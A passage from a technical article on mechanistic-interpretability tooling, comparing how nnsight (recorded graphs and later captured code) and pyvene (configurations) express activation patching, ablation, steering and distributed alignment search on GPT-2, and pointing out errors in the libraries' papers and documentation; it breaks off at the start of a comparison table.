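A graph can't run if an operation needs its own output as an input, because there would be no order in which to compute things. To prevent this, the paper restricts getters and setters. If a getter goes from a model value *v* to a component operation *a*′, and a setter goes from a component value *v*′ to a model operation *a*, then there must be no path along the arrows from *a* to *v*, and none from *v*′ to *a*′.

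The paper doesn't make clear whether the getter and the setter must belong to the same intervention. It defines getters and setters for each intervention separately, but states the rule as a condition on the whole intervention graph.

If the rule applies across all interventions, it forbids the paper's main example. The setter there leads into layer 16's down-projection and the getter reads the model's output, so the path between them runs through all the later layers. The rule would also forbid almost every other experiment in this field, because researchers change an activation to measure something downstream of it.

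If the rule applies only within one intervention, the Llama example passes, because the edit reads a value just before the place where it writes, and the read has no setter. But the rule can then miss a cycle that two interventions create together. In some models, such as GPT-J, the attention layer and the MLP in a block run in parallel, so both read the same residual stream and neither depends on the other. Suppose one intervention feeds the attention layer's output into the MLP, and another feeds the MLP's output into the attention layer. Either intervention works alone, but together they create a cycle in which each layer needs the other's output before it can run.

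The narrow reading is also too strict in some cases. In the steered toy network, the researcher might want to save *y* minus the new *h*, which is 8.5 − 2.5 = 6. The subtraction uses *h*\*, so it belongs to the same component as the edit. Its getter reads *y*, which is downstream of the setter, so the rule forbids it, even though *h*\*, *y* and the difference can be computed in that order.

The appendices don't settle which interpretation is right. An example in Appendix B.1 sets part of a module's output to zero and then saves that output, so reading after an edit is clearly normal, but the appendix doesn't mention the rule. Appendix E shows one getter and one setter on an abstract graph.

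A better condition is already in the paper's definition of *C*′, which says that the combined graph inherits the properties of *C*. One of those is having no cycles. It is enough to check the combined graph as a whole:

| Experiment | Rule across all interventions | Rule within each intervention | *C*′ has no cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit three neurons, save the output | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
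| Save *y* minus the new *h* | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Attention and MLP feed each other | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

The paper's rule is wrong because a path from a setter to a getter creates a cycle only if the value the getter reads also leads back to the setter, perhaps through other interventions. A program can test for a cycle by repeatedly deleting any node with no incoming arrows. If it can't delete every node, the graph has a cycle.

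An intervention graph in nnsight must be free of cycles and must also fit the order in which the model's code runs. GPT-J's code calls the attention layer before the MLP, although the mathematics would allow either order. An intervention that feeds the MLP's output into the attention layer creates no cycle on its own. But nnsight runs the graph's nodes as the hooks fire, and the MLP's output doesn't exist yet when the attention layer's hook fires.

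### Conditions on values that don't exist yet

Suppose a researcher wants to set *h* to zero in the toy network, but only when it is greater than 5. With the small recorder from earlier, they might write:

```python
if h > 5:
    Proxy(graph, "write", "h", 0)
```

Here `h > 5` returns another proxy rather than true or false, and Python treats most objects as true. The recorder therefore always adds the write, and the graph sets *h* to zero for every input. For *x* = 1, *h* is 2 and should stay unchanged, so the output should be 7, but the graph returns 1.

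When Python converts a proxy to true or false, it needs the result immediately, but the result isn't available until the model runs. Even a recorder that defines this conversion can do no better than raise an error. A fake tensor doesn't help, because it has a shape but no value to compare with 5.

An ordinary `if` works when Python can evaluate its condition while recording the graph. The paper's code for attribution patching, a faster approximation to activation patching that uses gradients, loops over a list of modules inside a trace. An `if` in that loop chooses between a module's input and its output according to the module's name. Python makes the choice during recording, and the graph contains only the branch it took. The graph is correct for those modules, but it doesn't include the condition, so someone who wanted to use the same experiment on other modules would have to go back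 to the code.

For conditions on activations, version 0.3 of nnsight added a conditional context:

```python
with model.trace(prompt) as tracer:
    out = layer.mlp.output
    with tracer.cond(out[0, -1].norm() > 50):
        out[:] = 0
```

nnsight records the inner block whatever the activation turns out to be, together with the condition, and decides whether to run it once the model has produced the value. Here it zeroes the MLP's output only if the vector at the last token is longer than 50. PyTorch has a similar operator for its own graphs. As PyTorch's *Control Flow* explains, `torch.cond` takes a condition and a function for each branch, and keeps all three in the graph.

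When a plain Python loop runs over ten batches, nnsight records its body ten times, which makes the graph ten times as long. The iterator context, also new in version 0.3, records the body once and runs it for each item. Since a graph without cycles can't contain a loop, the body has to be a separate graph that nnsight runs repeatedly. In the paper's add-on example, one such graph selects a batch, runs a trace on it and then updates the add-on's parameters.

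Version 0.3 brought replacements for several other pieces of everyday Python:

| Ordinary Python | What happens while recording | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| `print(h)` | Prints the proxy, not the value | Logging inside the trace |
| `list()` | Makes a normal list, outside the graph | Built-ins that nnsight can record |
| A function nnsight can't record | Receives a proxy and will probably fail | A wrapper that makes the call a node |
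| `total = total + h` in an iterator | Gives the name `total` to a new proxy | Updating an existing proxy |

The last of these is the easiest to get wrong. nnsight records the addition once, with the original `total` as its input, so every pass through the loop adds *h* to that starting value. After ten passes, the user has only the sum from the last pass.

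## How does nnsight run experiments now that it captures code instead?

Since version 0.5, nnsight has run the user's Python code alongside the model instead of recording operations in a graph. The NDIF team, which develops nnsight, released a preview of that version on 20 June 2025, eight weeks after presenting the graph design at ICLR. In the announcement, NDIF (2025) said users could run any code inside a trace ("no more proxies!"), access values within the forward pass more easily, and debug more easily.

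Switching to code capture made most of nnsight's substitutes for ordinary Python unnecessary. NDIF's *NNsight AI Agent Guide*, written for version 0.5 and later, describes the conditional context, the iterator context and the special lists and dictionaries as replaced or deprecated. Version 0.8.4, dated 23 November 2026, still captures code.

### From a block of code to a worker thread

The toy network can show the mechanism. Here the doubling step is a module of its own, so that nnsight can reach its output:

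```python
import torch
from nnsight import NNsight

class Double(torch.nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return 2 * x

class Toy(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.double = Double()

    def forward(self, x):
        return 3 * self.double(x) + x

toy = NNsight(Toy())

with toy.trace(torch.tensor([4.0])):
    h = toy.double.output
    if h > 5:
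        h[:] = 0
    y = toy.output.save()              # 4
```

Python would normally run the body of a `with` block straight away. nnsight does this instead:

1. It finds the source text of the block, parses it and skips the block.
2. It compiles the text into a function and starts that function in a worker thread, a separate line of execution within the same program.
3. The function runs as ordinary Python until it needs a value from the model. Here that happens at `toy.double.output`, and the worker waits.
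4. The model runs in the main thread. When the doubling module finishes, a PyTorch hook passes its real output, 8, to the worker. nnsight uses the hook once and then discards it.
5. The model waits while the worker carries on to its next request or to the end of the block.

Because 8 is greater than 5, the worker sets *h* to zero and the network returns 3 × 0 + 4 = 4. With *x* = 1, *h* is 2, so the condition is false and the network returns 7. The small recorder in the previous section gave 1 for this input.

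Only one thread runs at a time, so the result doesn't depend on which one happens to be faster.

Capturing code adds about 0.3 milliseconds per trace, according to NDIF, plus 0.03 to 0.2 milliseconds for each value the code requests. Reading all twelve blocks of GPT-2 takes about 6 milliseconds with twelve traces and 0.7 with one. nnsight also keeps the compiled code, so it compiles a trace inside a loop only once. Because nnsight needs the source text, traces may not work in code that a program generates as it runs.

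Errors would be confusing if they pointed to the compiled function, so nnsight translates them back to the user's file and line number. For example, requesting block 100 of GPT-2 raises an ordinary `IndexError` at the line containing the request.

### Values, swaps, skips and barriers

nnsight calls the messages that a worker sends to the main thread events. Four of them matter for writing experiments:

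| Event | Code that sends it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| VALUE | `toy.double.output` | The worker receives the module's output |
| SWAP | `toy.double.output = t` | `t` replaces the module's output |
| SKIP | `toy.double.skip(t)` | The module doesn't run, and `t` serves as its output |
| BARRIER | `barrier()` | The worker waits until other workers reach the same barrier |

The toy patch uses a VALUE event in the source run and a SWAP event in the base run:

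```python
with toy.trace(torch.tensor([4.0])):
    saved = toy.double.output.save()   # 8

with toy.trace(torch.tensor([1.0])):
    toy.double.output = saved
    y = toy.output.save()              # 25
```

Writing `toy.double.skip(saved)` in the second trace would also give 25, but the doubling step would never run. Skipping a large module can save time, though the code can't read anything inside a module that hasn't run.

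Some edits don't send a SWAP event. In the conditional example, `h = toy.double.output` sends a VALUE event and the worker receives the tensor. The edit that follows, `h[:] = 0`, is plain PyTorch. It changes the tensor in place before the model uses it, without sending nnsight a message. A log of the events would therefore include the reads of `h` and `y`, but not the edit that set `h` to zero.

### The running example

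The toy patch needs two traces because the basic `NNsight` wrapper can't combine several inputs into a batch. The wrapper for language models can, so both prompts of the running example fit into one forward pass. Each prompt goes in an `invoke` block, and each `invoke` block gets its own worker:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)
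block = model.transformer.h[5]
paris = model.tokenizer.encode(" Paris")[0]
rome = model.tokenizer.encode(" Rome")[0]

with model.trace() as tracer:
    barrier = tracer.barrier(2)

    # Source
    with tracer.invoke("The Eiffel Tower is in"):
        saved = block.output[:, -1]
        barrier()

    # Base
    with tracer.invoke("The Colosseum is in"):
        barrier()
        block.output[:, -1] = saved
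        logits = model.lm_head.output[0, -1]
        difference = (logits[paris] - logits[rome]).save()
```

The argument `dispatch=True` loads the weights immediately. The module `lm_head` is the unembedding step. The model processes both prompts together in one batch, but each worker receives only the rows for its own prompt. The metric is inside the trace this time, so nnsight captures it with the rest of the code.

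This is the sequence of events:

| Step | Event | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | VALUE | The source worker requests block 5's output and waits |
| 2 | BARRIER | The base worker reaches the barrier and waits |
| 3 | | The model runs blocks 0 to 5 on both prompts |
| 4 | | The source worker receives its row and stores the last token's vector in `saved` |
| 5 | BARRIER | The source worker reaches the barrier, so nnsight releases both workers |
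| 6 | VALUE | The base worker requests block 5's output, receives its row and writes `saved` over the last token |
| 7 | VALUE | The base worker requests the logits and waits |
| 8 | | The model runs blocks 6 to 11 and the unembedding |
| 9 | | The base worker receives its logits and computes the difference |

The patch has to happen while the model is paused at block 5, because it is too late to change block 5's output once block 6 has started.

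#### What the barrier prevents

Without the two calls to `barrier()`, the base worker would start while the source worker was still waiting for block 5. Python evaluates the right-hand side of an assignment first, so the base worker would look up `saved` before requesting block 5's output. The variable wouldn't exist yet, and the run would stop with a `NameError`.

NDIF's documentation is inconsistent about whether workers need a barrier to share values. Its *nnsight* page for version 0.6.2 says the second worker runs after the first has finished, and gives an example that copies token embeddings from one prompt to another without a barrier. The guide contains nearly the same example, but elsewhere it says that such code fails with a `NameError`. The page's description can't be right when the first worker reads the final logits, because that worker finishes only after the model's last layer,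 when it is too late for the second to edit anything earlier in the same pass. The guide's rule of thumb is to use a barrier whenever two workers access the same module and share a value.

The `CROSS_INVOKER` setting, which is on by default, lets workers share variables. NNsight's release notes for version 0.5.13 suggest that most users turn it off to save time. With it off, `saved` would not reach the base worker, and the patch would fail.

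A simpler option is to run the two prompts in separate traces, as in the toy patch. This takes a second forward pass, but the source run can stop after block 5 because the experiment uses none of its later activations. NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices* recommends calling `tracer.stop()` when an experiment needs only intermediate activations.

#### Three details of the encoding

Putting both prompts in one batch can require padding. If it does, index `-1` is the last real token of both prompts only when the padding is on the left, which users can check with `model.tokenizer.padding_side`. Running each prompt in a separate trace avoids the problem.

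The prompts also lack the start-of-text token that TransformerLens adds by default. In an example on NDIF's *nnsight* page for version 0.8.4, running "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" through GPT-2 gives ten positions, one for each token in the text itself. So the code above is not quite the same experiment as the TransformerLens version, even though the block, position and operation match.

Older nnsight scripts use `block.output[0]` where this one has `block.output`. According to the version 0.6.2 page, a GPT-2 block returned a tuple whose first item was the residual stream. The 0.8.4 page describes the output as a plain tensor, so `[0]` now selects the first prompt in the batch. Some old code will fail because the result has one fewer axis than expected, but other code will run with a different effect. For example, `block.output[0][:, -1] = 0` used to zero all 768 dimensions at the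 last token. On a plain tensor, it zeroes only the last of those dimensions, at every token of the first prompt.

### An ablation and a steering edit

The TransformerLens example ablated head 8 in GPT-2's first attention layer by zeroing its value vectors. GPT-2's own code has no separate module for each head, but the last step of the attention layer, `c_proj`, receives the results of all twelve heads side by side. Each head takes up 64 numbers, so head 8, counting from zero, has indices 512 to 575:

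```python
with model.trace("The Colosseum is in"):
    model.transformer.h[0].attn.c_proj.input[:, :, 512:576] = 0
    ablated = model.lm_head.output[0, -1].save()
```

This is the same ablation, because a head whose value vectors are all zero outputs zeros. But the user has to work out the indices, and indices that are off by 64 would ablate a neighbouring head without raising an error.

For steering, let `v` be a vector of 768 numbers, such as the difference between the two prompts' activations after block 5:

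```python
with model.trace("The Colosseum is in"):
    block.output[:, -1] += 2.0 * v
    steered = model.lm_head.output[0, -1].save()
```

Both edits change a tensor in place, which can spoil a comparison. If the user saves `block.output` as `before`, edits it in place, and saves it again as `after`, both names refer to the same tensor. Their difference is zero, so the edit appears to have done nothing. Saving a copy with `.clone()` before the edit avoids this.

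### Why the order of the lines matters

Within a worker, code has to request values in the order the model computes them. This trace breaks the rule:

```python
with model.trace("The Colosseum is in"):
    late = model.transformer.h[5].output.save()
    early = model.transformer.h[2].output.save()
```

When the worker receives block 5's output, block 2 has already finished and won't run again in this pass. If nnsight let the worker wait for block 2's output, the worker would wait forever. NDIF's documentation sometimes calls this a deadlock, but its lists of errors give an `OutOfOrderError` that names the missed value. If the worker requests a module that the model never calls, nnsight raises a `ValueError` after the model has finished.

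In the graph version, the two lines could go in either order, because each node ran when its own module's hook fired. Now the user has to know the order of the forward pass. The advantage is that a single worker's code, read from top to bottom, follows the order of the model's computation.

Swapping the lines fixes the example. If that is inconvenient, the user can add another worker by calling `tracer.invoke()` without a prompt. This worker has access to the whole batch and can make its own requests from the start of the pass. This method also works with the basic `NNsight` wrapper because it adds no input to the batch.

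Gradients follow the reverse order, because the backward pass starts at the output. To get gradients for blocks 5 and 10, the code must first read both activations during the forward pass, then request the gradient at block 10 before the one at block 5.

Waiting can also cause trouble when a model generates several tokens. The loop `for step in tracer.iter[:]` runs code at every generation step but has no fixed end, so after the last token the worker keeps waiting for another step, and any code after the loop never runs. nnsight gives only a warning, and the user may not notice the problem until a variable is missing. A loop with a limit, such as `tracer.iter[:5]`, avoids this problem if the model generates at least that many tokens.

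### Reaching operations inside a module

nnsight can reach values inside a module without manual changes to the model's code, whereas TransformerLens needs added hook points. When the user accesses `.source`, nnsight rewrites the module's forward method to put hooks around the function and method calls within it.

Printing `model.transformer.h[0].attn.source` shows the method's code, with a name beside each operation. Two of the lines in the guide's example are:

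| Name | Code |
|---|---|
| `attention_interface_0` | `attn_output, attn_weights = attention_interface(...)` |
| `self_c_proj_0` | `attn_output = self.c_proj(attn_output)` |

Each operation has an input and an output, just like a module. This line zeroes the result of the second operation:

```python
model.transformer.h[0].attn.source.self_c_proj_0.output[:] = 0
```

If an operation calls another function, the user can apply `.source` again to look inside that one.

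The names are convenient, but users still have to read the code to know which values they are getting. The guide's recipe for extracting attention weights saves `attention_interface_0.output[0]`, but according to the printed code, the function returns the attention output first and the weights second. The recipe should use `[1]`, although some fast attention routines don't return weights at all. The names also come from the model's source code, so tidying up that code can change them without changing what the model computes.

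### What is still deferred, and what is no longer a graph

nnsight captures the whole trace block first, so the code still doesn't run where the user wrote it. Each request for a value waits until the model has computed it, but between requests the code runs immediately on real tensors. `print` shows actual numbers, `breakpoint()` opens Python's debugger in the middle of the forward pass, and ordinary conditions and loops work. The running total that was easy to get wrong in the iterator context now adds up correctly.

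The price is that nnsight no longer has a complete list of operations before the run. It has source text, a parsed version of that text and a compiled function. None of these necessarily shows which activations the experiment will change:

```python
import nnsight

with model.trace("The Colosseum is in"):
    ablated = nnsight.save([])
    for i, layer in enumerate(model.transformer.h):
        out = layer.mlp.output
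        if out[0, -1].norm() > 50:
            out[:] = 0
            ablated.append(i)
    logits = model.lm_head.output.save()
```

This experiment could ablate any combination of GPT-2's twelve MLPs, including none. Which ones it ablates depends on the prompt, and each ablation can affect the MLPs after it. A program couldn't predict the outcome from the graph in version 0.3 either, but it could list in advance the twelve conditional writes the graph would have contained. With captured code, a program has to work out what the loop does, or run it. The user chose to record the ablations in the list `ablated`, which is empty until the model runs.

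The captured text also leaves out the steps inside helper functions, which the graph recorded. If the trace calls `ablate_large_mlps(model)`, the text shows only that call. For steering, the text keeps the strength of 2.0, which the graph lost, but it identifies the vector only by its variable name, `v`.

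## How does pyvene write an experiment as a configuration?

pyvene splits an experiment into two parts. A configuration states, as data, which activation to change and what kind of change to make. A function call then supplies the prompts, the token positions and usually the replacement values. A program can read the configuration without having to interpret any code, which is no longer true of an nnsight trace. But one configuration can belong to many different experiments, so it specifies less than it first appears to.

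### The configuration and the wrapped model

The configuration is an object called `IntervenableConfig`. Four settings do most of the work. The defaults come from Stanford NLP's *pyvene.models.configuration_intervenable_model.IntervenableConfig*, part of the reference documentation by the research group that develops the library:

| Setting | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `layer` | Which block, counting from zero | 0 |
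| `component` | Which activation in that block | `block_output`, the residual stream leaving it |
| `intervention_type` | What to do to the activation | `VanillaIntervention`, which replaces it |
| `mode` | Whether several interventions act together or one after another | `parallel` |

If the user leaves out a setting, pyvene uses the default. Wu and colleagues define a custom intervention that multiplies an activation by 0.3, and their configuration doesn't specify a layer or component. The intervention therefore acts on the residual stream after block 0, but a reader could only learn this from the documentation.

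The built-in types cover the standard interventions. `ZeroIntervention` ablates, `AdditionIntervention` steers, `NoiseIntervention` adds noise, and `CollectIntervention` saves an activation without changing it.

A second object, `IntervenableModel`, combines the configuration with a PyTorch model. It looks up names such as `mlp_output` in a table that gives the matching module for each type of model. Users can add model types, as Wu does for T5 in *Introduction to pyvene* (2024), the library's main tutorial. One entry in Wu's table maps `attention_input` to the attention layer's output, so anyone who copied the table and asked for `attention_input` would change the wrong activation, although their configuration would look correct.

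### The running example

```python
import pyvene as pv
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
gpt2 = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("gpt2")

# Configuration
config = pv.IntervenableConfig({
    "layer": 5,
    "component": "block_output",
    "intervention_type": pv.VanillaIntervention})
patcher = pv.IntervenableModel(config, model=gpt2)

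# Call
source = tokenizer("The Eiffel Tower is in", return_tensors="pt")
base = tokenizer("The Colosseum is in", return_tensors="pt")
last = (source.input_ids.shape[1] - 1, base.input_ids.shape[1] - 1)
_, patched = patcher(base, [source], {"sources->base": last})

# Metric
paris = tokenizer.encode(" Paris")[0]
rome = tokenizer.encode(" Rome")[0]
difference = patched.logits[0, -1, paris] - patched.logits[0, -1, rome]
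```

The pair `last` holds the index of each prompt's last token, because the prompts may split into different numbers of tokens. As in the nnsight version, there is no start-of-text token.

pyvene carries out the patch with two kinds of PyTorch hook. It calls them getters and setters, the names nnsight's designers used for edges in a graph.

1. When the user creates `patcher`, pyvene looks up `block_output` for layer 5 and finds the output of GPT-2's block 5.
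2. The call runs the source prompt. When block 5 finishes, a getter hook saves the vector at the source's last token.
3. pyvene then runs the base prompt with a setter hook on the same block. The setter passes the base vector and the saved vector to `VanillaIntervention`, which returns the saved one, and writes the result into the block's output.
4. Blocks 6 to 11 run on the changed residual stream, and the call returns a pair of outputs.

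The first item in the returned pair is the output of the base run without the patch, but it is `None` unless the user passes `output_original_output=True`. The second is the output of the patched run. The rescaled effect from the first section also needs the source run's output, which the call doesn't return, so the user has to run the source prompt again.

### An ablation and a steering edit

pyvene can address a single attention head by name, so the user doesn't have to work out which 64 numbers belong to it:

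```python
ablator = pv.IntervenableModel({
    "layer": 0,
    "component": "head_attention_value_output",
    "unit": "h.pos",
    "intervention_type": pv.ZeroIntervention}, model=gpt2)

_, ablated = ablator(
    base, unit_locations={"base": pv.GET_LOC((8, last[1]))})
```

The setting `"unit": "h.pos"` means a location consists of a head and a token position. The call specifies head 8 and the last token, so this ablation is smaller than the ones in TransformerLens and nnsight, which zeroed the head at every token.

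For steering, let `v` again be the difference between the two prompts' activations after block 5:

```python
steerer = pv.IntervenableModel({
    "layer": 5,
    "component": "block_output",
    "intervention_type": pv.AdditionIntervention}, model=gpt2)

_, steered = steerer(base, unit_locations={"base": last[1]},
                     source_representations=2.0 * v)
```

As in nnsight's graph, Python multiplies the strength by the vector before the library receives either.

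pyvene can also steer a model while it writes. Wu and colleagues add 0.3 times the embedding of "happy" or "sad" to every MLP output in TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. The tutorial prints a story steered towards "happy" in which the heroine still cries partway through, and it prints no unsteered story for comparison, so the example shows how to write the intervention but not how well it works. The documentation is also inconsistent about whether this feature exists. The entry for `generate` in Stanford NLP's *pyvene.models.intervenable_base.IntervenableModel* describes support for interventions in the prompt only.

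A configuration can contain a Python function instead of a built-in intervention type. The function receives the base and source activations and returns the new activation, so it is as hard for a program to interpret as a TransformerLens hook. The tutorial guarantees saving and loading only for the built-in types.

### What a saved configuration specifies

These are the places where the running example's code records each item:

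| Item | Where the code records it |
|---|---|
| Model | The loading call, without a revision |
| Inputs | The call |
| Module and layer | The configuration |
| Token position | The call |
| Dimensions | The call, in an argument called `subspaces`; all 768 if left out |
| Operation | The configuration, as the name of a class |
| Replacement value | The call, through the source prompt |
| Order | The configuration has the mode; the call says which prompt feeds which |
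| Metric | The lines after the call |
| Software versions | Nowhere |

If the user saved this configuration, the file would specify that something replaces the residual stream after block 5 at one token position. It would not specify the prompts or which token to patch, so it describes a family of experiments, and a colleague who had only the file could not compute the logit difference.

A user can put a constant replacement value in the configuration instead of in the call. The tutorial does this with vectors of zeros for four layers, and each vector appears as "PLACEHOLDER" in the printed result. Wu warns that users who take replacement values from other prompts still need access to that data, and suggests uploading it separately.

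Saved files can be hard to read even for the settings they do include. One configuration on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, comes from pyreft, a related library that uses pyvene. It records the location as an unlabeled list that starts with 8, "block_output", "pos", 1 and 4, followed by eight empty entries. The printed configuration in the tutorial shows that 8 is the layer, 1 is the maximum number of positions, and 4 is the rank of a trained intervention. A second such file on Hugging Face has lists of fourteen entries instead of thirteen, and gives the operation as the text `<class 'pyreft.interventions.LoreftIntervention'>`, which a computer can't interpret without pyreft. The first file records the version of Transformers, the library that loads the model, but not the version of pyvene or pyreft.

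A saved intervention can be much closer to complete when its values are fixed and it acts at every position. For example, the Hugging Face repository *intervenable_honest_llama2_chat_7B* contains a configuration and, in separate files, steering vectors meant to make a Llama 2 model more truthful. The package is about 0.14 megabytes, and a user has to add only the model and a prompt.

In the running example, the missing parts are text and whole numbers, so the author could easily save them in the same file as the configuration. This is an advantage over TransformerLens, where the token position is usually inside a function.

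### Parallel and serial interventions

A configuration can list several interventions, and `mode` determines how they combine. Wu and colleagues illustrate both modes with the base prompt "The capital of Spain is" and two sources, "The language of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is". In each case they want GPT-2 to behave as if the prompt were "The language of Italy is".

| Mode | First intervention | Second intervention |
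|---|---|---|
| Parallel | After block 3, copy "language" from the first source into the base | After block 3, copy "Italy" from the second source into the base |
| Serial | After block 3, copy "language" from the first source into the second source | After block 10, copy "is" from the changed second source into the base |

In parallel mode, both source runs are ordinary runs, and the base run receives two patches. In serial mode, the second source run is itself an intervention experiment. GPT-2 has seven more blocks in which to combine "language" with "Italy" before pyvene copies the result into the base. The call specifies the route with a dictionary:

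```python
{"source_0->source_1": 1, "source_1->base": 4}
```

The numbers are token positions, counting from zero.

In the tutorial's output, " Italian" is the fourth most likely next token in both modes, with a probability of 3.4% in parallel and 3.6% in serial. Neither the paper nor the tutorial gives its probability in the unpatched run, so readers can't tell how much the patches raised it.

### Interventions with learned parameters

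So far the user has chosen which dimensions to patch. But a model may store a concept along a direction that mixes all 768 of its dimensions, rather than in a few of them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) tries to find that direction by training the intervention.

DAS learns a rotation of the activation space. It expresses the base and source activations in the rotated coordinates, replaces the first *k* coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates the result back. If *R* is the matrix containing the first *k* rows of the rotation, the new activation is:

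*b*\* = *b* + *R*ᵀ(*Rs* − *Rb*)

Here *b* and *s* are the base and source activations. The rows of *R* have length one and are perpendicular to each other.

Suppose an activation has two dimensions, with *k* = 1 and *R* = (0.6, 0.8). If the base is *b* = (1, 2) and the source is *s* = (12, 0), then *Rb* = 2.2 and *Rs* = 7.2. The difference is 5, so DAS adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to the base and gets (4, 6). This new activation matches the source along *R* and the base in the perpendicular direction. Swapping just the first or second original dimension would have given (12, 2) or (1, 0), respectively.

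To find *R*, the researcher chooses what the model should output after the swap and trains *R* to produce it, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Wu and colleagues use "The capital of Spain is" as the base and "The capital of Italy is" as the source, and swap one direction at the country's token after block 8. The target is " Rome". In the configuration, only two settings differ from an ordinary patch:

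```python
{"layer": 8, "component": "block_output",
 "low_rank_dimension": 1,
 "intervention_type": pv.LowRankRotatedSpaceIntervention}
```

A single pair of prompts would be poor evidence. With 768 adjustable numbers, training might find a direction that pushes GPT-2 towards " Rome" but is unrelated to capitals in general. The researcher needs many pairs and should test the trained direction on pairs not used in training.

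The configuration records that *k* is 1, but pyvene saves the learned direction in a separate file. A colleague without that file could repeat the training but not rerun the trained intervention. pyvene can also train the model's own weights during interventions, and researchers use this to build a chosen causal structure into a network.

### Acting at one time step

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and uses the same module at every step. A PyTorch hook on that module therefore runs at every step, even if the researcher wants to change only one.

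For example, let *h* start at 0 and become 2*h* + *x* at each step. With the inputs 1, 1, 1, its values are 1, 3 and 7. If a researcher sets *h* to zero at the second step only, the values are 1, 0 and 1. An ordinary hook would set it to zero at every step and give 0, 0 and 0.

pyvene handles this by keeping a counter for each hook and acting only at the step the user chose. Wu and colleagues say that the hooks in all previous libraries fail on recurrent models. This is too strong, because a user can put a counter in the hook function:

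```python
calls = 0

def zero_second_step(module, inputs, output):
    global calls
    calls += 1
    if calls == 2:
        return torch.zeros_like(output)
```

This works once, but the user must reset `calls` before the next sequence. In pyvene, the user sets the unit to `"t"`, for time, in the configuration and passes the step as a number in the call.

The paper's example for a GRU, a common type of recurrent network, passes a base sequence, a source sequence and the pair `(6, 3)`. Its configuration uses `ZeroIntervention`, so it sets the base state to zero whatever the source contains. The inputs make the example look like a patch that copies the state at step 6 of the source into step 3 of the base, but that would require `VanillaIntervention`. The tutorial contains the same code, so comparing it with the paper wouldn't reveal the problem, but a reader can find it in the configuration.

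### Two case studies

Wu and colleagues first reproduce a well-known result on where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Meng and colleagues originally found it with causal tracing, which adds noise to the tokens of the subject, such as "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown". The method then restores the clean value of an activation and measures how far the probability of the right answer recovers. The code restores one layer at a time for the residual stream, but ten neighbouring layers together for the MLP and attention layers, or fewer near the ends of the model.

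The main experiment takes about 20 lines of code. It covers three kinds of activation, 48 layers and 7 token positions, or 1,008 interventions in total. The token position is passed when the intervention is called, so 144 configurations are enough for all of them. The heat maps show the two sites that Meng and colleagues found, an early one at the end of the subject and a late one at the final token. Wu and colleagues say they fully reproduce the original figure, but report no measure of how closely the two agree.

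The reproduction is good evidence that pyvene can express a complicated published experiment in little code. It doesn't make the scientific finding more robust, because it uses the same corruption method as the original, and Zhang and Nanda showed how much the MLP peak depends on that method. The printed configuration names `NoiseIntervention` but doesn't specify the amount of noise or a random seed.

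The second case study compares DAS with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict information from activations. The prompts have the form "John walked because", and Pythia-6.9B must complete them with "he" or "she". It always chooses correctly for the study's 47 typically male and 10 typically female names. At every layer and token position, Wu and colleagues train a linear probe to predict the pronoun, and train DAS to find one direction that changes it. If they replace the activation's value along that direction in a prompt about Sarah with the value from a prompt about John, the model should answer "he".

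The probe reaches 100% accuracy almost everywhere, while DAS succeeds at far fewer layers and positions. These results are compatible because the name's own position can still contain the gender in late layers, after attention has copied it to the final token. A probe can read it there, but changing it has no effect because the model no longer uses that copy.

The probe's score is also less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that always answered "he" would be right 82% of the time if the examples used all the names equally often. A failure of DAS doesn't prove that the model ignores an activation, since the model might use several directions there or the training might have missed the right one. Arora's notebook for this task, *Causal Evaluation of Probes* (2024), uses Pythia-70M, which is about a hundred times smaller than the model tested here.

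### Checking the paper against the tutorials

As the first section noted, the paper calls index 3 the "3rd token" in one place and the "fourth token" in another. The tutorial's text also calls it the third, but its code shows that it is the fourth. Wu zeroes an activation in "The capital of Spain is" both by giving pyvene the location 3 and by using a function that directly zeroes index 3 of the five positions, and the outputs match. Python counts from zero, so location 3 is "Spain" rather than "of". The paper is also inconsistent about "language", at index 1, which it calls the second token in the parallel example and the first in the serial one.

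The causal tracing code contains a different kind of mistake. The printed function ends with `return config`, but the code that calls it expects two values:

```python
t_config, n_r = tracing_config(l, s, w)
```

Python would stop here with an error. The missing value is the number of layers to restore, so changing the function's last line to `return config, e - s` would fix the error. In the tutorial, the function returns one value, as its caller expects. But the tutorial builds the wrapped model without running the trace, so it doesn't test the paper's loop. Arora's notebook *Causal Tracing (ROME)* (2023) contains the full replication.

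A third mistake is in the paper's example of adding noise, where the code creates `noising_config` but then passes `config` to the model. In a fresh session, this would raise an error because `config` doesn't exist. In a notebook that already has a `config` from an earlier experiment, the code could run with the wrong intervention. The tutorial uses one name throughout.

These mistakes are in the paper, not the library. Running the printed code in a fresh session would have revealed two of the three, but not the wrong token number, which is in a comment that Python ignores.

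Users who find a problem in pyvene itself may have to wait for a fix. PyPI (2025), the Python package index, lists seventeen releases between January 2024 and 26 May 2025. The last, version 0.1.8, was still the newest in mid-November 2026, although the package's description says it is under active development. According to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, developers were still changing the code on 1 September 2025, and the project had 17 open issues. `IntervenableConfig` builds on a class from Transformers, which has kept changing, so a saved pyvene experiment should include the versions of both libraries.

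## Which experiments fit a graph or configuration, and which need code?

Patching, ablation and steering fit all four forms described so far: TransformerLens's hook functions, nnsight's original recorded graph, the code that nnsight captures now, and pyvene's configuration. Harder experiments separate them. Here are five:

- A threshold edit changes an activation only if some measurement of it is large enough. Lee, Padhi and colleagues, in *Programming refusal with conditional activation steering*, use this idea to steer a model on some prompts and leave it alone on others.
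- Step-by-step steering adds a vector at selected steps of generation.
- Path patching changes an activation along only one route through the model.
- An edit inside attention changes a value that the model's code computes partway through a function, with no module of its own.
- A training loop adjusts the parameters of an intervention over many runs.

| Experiment | Hook function | Recorded graph | Captured code | Configuration |
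|---|---|---|---|---|
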